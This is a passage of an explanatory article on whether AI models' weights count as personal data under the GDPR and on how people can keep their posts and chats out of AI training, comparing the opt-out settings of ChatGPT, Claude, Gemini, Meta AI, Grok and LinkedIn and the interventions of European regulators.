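The right to erasure may extend to a model's weights if they contain personal data. Otherwise, people can make claims only about the training set, the chats and the outputs. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a model memorises personal information from its training text, the model itself could count as personal data under the GDPR.

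The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the opposite view in July 2024. It argued that word fragments (tokens) such as "Mü" and "ller" carry no information about anyone, and that the weights record patterns of language. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or something that belongs to them. The Commissioner thought tokens and weights had no such link. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

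The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file on a laptop contains no personal data, since the file consists of numbers that stand for single characters, and none of those numbers relates to anyone on its own. Hamburg's best reply is that a computer can restore the file exactly, whereas nothing can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but Schrems's complaint is about one date, so it doesn't depend on restoring the whole training set.

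In experiments, researchers have got models to reproduce training text, including personal information. Hamburg answered that a matching output could be a coincidence, and that such attacks take so much skill, time and money that the law shouldn't count them as a realistic way to identify someone. Nasr and colleagues (2023) had put the cost of one attack at about $200. Hamburg replied that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

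Researchers need that comparison to prove where an output came from, but a woman who sees her own phone number in a chatbot's answer can tell the number is hers without it.

Five months later, the EDPB rejected Hamburg's general rule in Opinion 28/2024. It said models trained on personal data can't be considered anonymous in every case, and that authorities must assess each one. A model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The company can support its claim of anonymity with documents on how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists attacks.

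The words "intentionally or not" cover ordinary users as well as attackers. The Swiss law firm VISCHER similarly describes the prompt as the key that identifies a person. Whether people are reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application.

OpenAI's own tests are some evidence against Hamburg's view. In an evaluation called PersonQA, the company asked its models about publicly available facts about individuals, without giving them access to the web. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that scores ranged from 15.5 per cent correct for gpt-oss-20b, a small model, to 70 per cent for GPT-4.5, with an average of 41 per cent. Without the web, a model can draw only on the question and its weights, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a score of 70 per cent.

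OpenAI got these answers by asking questions, without attacking the model. The EDPB did not quantify "insignificant", but it is hard to see how GPT-4.5 could pass the second part of the test for the people in that evaluation. The results are much weaker evidence about private individuals. A model may retain nothing usable from a forum post that appeared once, which PersonQA did not test. The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits this evidence better than Hamburg's rule, but it requires a company to show that its model is anonymous for everyone in the training data, which is difficult.

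A wrong birthday is poor evidence of what the model contains, since the date may be made up. But Hamburg's paper accepts that people can demand rectification of a chatbot's output when it gives false information about them. The DPC may therefore be able to decide whether OpenAI must correct ChatGPT's answer about Schrems's birthday without first deciding whether the model contains personal data.

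## Can people keep their data out of AI training?

People can keep only some of their data out of AI training. A ChatGPT user can keep most future chats out by changing one setting. Withdrawing data a company has already trained on is much harder, and people have very little control over what others write about them.

In April 2024, a year after the ChatGPT story, WIRED published *How to Stop Your Data From Being Used to Train AI*, a guide by Burgess and Reece Rogers to companies' opt-outs. According to Emory ScholarBlogs' *Can you truly opt-out of AI data collection?*, the guide covered chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity), workplace and creative software such as Slack, Grammarly and Adobe, the question site Quora, and publishing platforms including WordPress, Tumblr and Substack. Some companies had a setting, others wanted an email, and a few offered something vague that didn't really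 opt anyone out. The blogger was frustrated that Instagram, TikTok, Apple and X were missing. By October 2024, the guide also included LinkedIn, X's chatbot Grok, and advice for people with their own websites, according to *Wired Offers Helpful Article* (Lee, 2024).

### Settings, objections and robots.txt

An account setting controls whether a company trains on what someone types or posts while using its service. Changing the setting is quick and requires no reason, but the company decides what it covers. OpenAI calls its setting "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists several things the setting does not cover. Voice mode has its own control, and so do the working environments of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even when the user has turned the setting off.

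The switch doesn't affect text that OpenAI scraped from the web. Europeans can object to the use of their data in that text under Article 21 of the GDPR, even if they have no account. They have to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. In practice, the company also has to find the data. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, says that people can object or ask for deletion, but warns that "these rights are limited" and that handling such requests for training data is complex.

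Website owners can use robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away from some or all of a site. The request can apply to an AI company's crawler but not a search engine's. Crawlers can ignore it, though, and it doesn't remove copies already made. It also doesn't help people who posted on somebody else's forum, because only the site's owner can edit the file. CSIRO's *AI is trained on your images and websites* (2025) says owners can stop AI crawlers only "to a point". Some frustrated owners feed the crawlers false data, according to the technology site Built In.

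### A chat before and after the switch

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a rash on Monday, turns training off on Tuesday and starts a new chat about the rash on Wednesday. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they won't normally train their chatbots on Wednesday's chat, but they treat Monday's differently.

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations after someone opts out. That promise doesn't cover earlier chats, which also stay in the user's history unless deleted. According to *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic goes further by also excluding stored chats from future training runs, although they remain in any run that has already started.

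Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting applies to future chats. Users can delete earlier chats, but if a human reviewer has already seen one, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

People who opt out of training can also undo that choice by accident when they rate an answer. If they give it a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats along with the feedback. Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Users probably don't expect this when they complain about one bad answer.

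The simplest protection for a single sensitive question is a temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat. None of the three companies uses these chats to improve its chatbot, but he should avoid the feedback buttons there too.

### A post by the user, and a post about her

HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Hamburg Commissioner, explains how users can object to Meta's training. On 27 May 2025, Meta began training on public posts, including old ones, by adult users in the EU. If a woman who wrote a public Facebook post in 2012 objected before that day and Meta confirmed her objection, her post stayed out. If she objected in July, Meta may already have used it, and her objection covers only later training. She doesn't have to give a reason, but she must object separately for each account unless she has linked them.

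Her objection doesn't cover a public photo of her that her brother posted. Meta can train on that photo unless he objects too, so she has to persuade him to object or get the photo deleted. If she had no Meta account, she could use a separate form for data that Meta took from the web or bought from other companies, but that form asks for more detail and supporting documents.

This gap is large because a private person may post very little and still appear in relatives' photos, club newsletters and local news stories. Her account settings don't control those pages. In 2023 Italy made OpenAI add an objection form for non-users, which is closer to what she needs, but she still has to know that the data exists.

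### How regulators changed the choices

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train on Europeans' public posts. The DPC raised concerns, noyb filed complaints, and Meta paused the plan in June. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists several changes Meta made before it started training in May 2025. Meta notified users in both 2024 and 2025, gave them longer to respond, and made the objection form simpler and available inside its apps. It also updated its filters for training data and outputs. The DPC required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked.

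Meta said in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that the EDPB's December 2024 opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". This overstates the opinion, which did not judge any particular company. The DPC also asked Meta for further changes after the opinion was published.

According to a 2024 legal briefing by Kelly and O'Shea, X turned on data sharing by default for EU users and only later added an opt-out. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, but the complainants said its September 2023 privacy policy didn't make clear how that applied to training Grok. The DPC went to Ireland's High Court, and X agreed to stop using certain EU posts for Grok. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* summarizes this and other interventions.

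In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had trained Grok on EU users' public posts lawfully and transparently. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among that year's new inquiries. The DPC had dealt with Meta through supervision, which its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary engagement that lets the regulator influence products before launch.

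LinkedIn suspended training on British users' data in 2024 after the UK regulator, the ICO, raised concerns. It resumed in 2025 with a simpler opt-out and a longer notice period, according to the ICO's updated *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). In the EU, LinkedIn planned to start on 3 November 2025. The Dutch authority said it had extreme concerns about training by default, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. After talks with the DPC, LinkedIn used less personal data, excluded under-18s and added filters for sensitive information, according to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2025).

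Meta's and LinkedIn's users got clearer notices and more time, but both companies could still train on a user's public posts unless that user acted.

### What the companies offer

Claude used to be an exception. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic still describes this training as something users choose to allow, but its revised terms let it train on chats unless they turn the setting off.

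TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles* covers LinkedIn's setting, and *LinkedIn can start using your posts for AI training from this week* covers its limits. Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) describes one extra protection for members in the EEA (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. LinkedIn won't pass their data to its owner, Microsoft, for training generative AI without further notice.

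| Service | Training by default? | Where the control is | Does it reach past data? | What differs in Europe | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | No, it covers new conversations | Right to object to scraped data, including for non-users | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude | Yes, on consumer accounts | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Stored chats leave future runs, but not runs already started | Same switch, plus the GDPR right to object | Anthropic, August 2026 |
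| Gemini | Yes, for adults | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | No, but users can delete past chats that no reviewer has seen | Same switch, plus requests to object or correct | Google, May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Yes, for adults' public posts and for chats with Meta AI | Objection form in the Facebook and Instagram apps | Old posts leave future training only | Notices and an objection form that needs no reason | HmbBfDI, May 2025 |
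| Grok | Yes, for EU users of X in 2024 | Opt-out setting on X | X agreed to stop using certain EU posts | DPC inquiry since April 2025 | Kelly and O'Shea, 2024 |
| LinkedIn | Yes, in the EU since November 2025 | Settings, Data privacy, "Data for Generative AI Improvement" | Future training only | Limits on sharing with Microsoft | TechRadar, 2025 |

OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so a person may have more protection at work than at home.

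Sources conflict on whether people can use Meta's form to object to training on their conversations with Meta AI. The Hamburg page says they can't, but a copy of the form from Meta says the objection covers those conversations as well as public posts. Anyone who wants to be safe should assume the Hamburg page is right and keep private matters out of the chat.

### Is an opt-out a real choice?

Meta argues that its AI needs a wide range of European data to learn dialects, local knowledge and how people in different countries use humour and sarcasm. It also says that its objection form is easy to find and use, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

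The first point is plausible, since a model trained on little Slovenian will probably be bad at Slovenian jokes. That is a reason to want many people's posts, but it doesn't explain why the company shouldn't ask first. Presumably it doesn't ask because too few people would say yes. Anthropic's decision to drop its opt-in is some evidence of this, although Anthropic had built a successful chatbot while the opt-in was in place.

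Critics object that users have to do all the work. Nienke Kingma, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Amsterdam, complained that LinkedIn had introduced its default "quietly" and that members must actively turn it off. Built In says that opting out typically means going through several layers of settings, which becomes tedious across many sites. The label "Keep Activity" doesn't help much either, because it sounds like a choice about chat history and doesn't mention training. Tech.co's *How to Stop LinkedIn From Using Your Data to Train Its AI* points out that LinkedIn's switch covers only models that generate content, so anyone who objects to other kinds of training needs a separate form.

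Some opt-outs also remove useful features. According to Google, turning off Keep Activity disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps, Photos and YouTube. A user who wants Gemini to check a calendar therefore has to let Google train on their chats, which makes it hard to call the choice free. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can refuse training and keep their chat history. Anthropic users even benefit from refusing, because the company then keeps their chats for 30 days instead of five years.

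The complaint that opt-outs come too late is strongest for scraped text, which companies collected before most people had heard of a chatbot. Experts cited in ABC News' *One Tech Tip* (2024) thought it was probably too late to remove any of that text. The complaint is weaker for Facebook and LinkedIn posts because those users got a warning, though a warning helps only the people who read it. *LinkedIn and your data* (2025), from Luxembourg's regulator, CNPD, urged members to object before 3 November because the system could not "unlearn" their data afterwards.

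### When someone else's AI agent reads the message

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, create a harder version of the problem with the brother's photo. If he connects an agent to his email, it can read everything his sister has sent him. She may not know he uses one, and she has no setting she can change to prevent this.

In November 2026, X confirmed that it had stopped training on data its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, at the DPC's request. The concern was material about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relayed a report by POLITICO.

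On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) says that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". This goes well beyond what the DPC asked of Meta in 2025, when it accepted an objection form for public posts. If the companies keep their word, the sister's emails will stay out of training without her or her brother doing anything.

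It is less clear what happens if he pastes one of her messages into a chatbot himself. In March 2026 Meta clarified that it may train on private messages that someone in a conversation chooses to share with its AI. The DPC's statement may have made that policy out of date, but it mainly covers agents that have access to whole accounts. The DPC was still negotiating over health data and other sensitive information, which only some of the companies had promised not to use for training.
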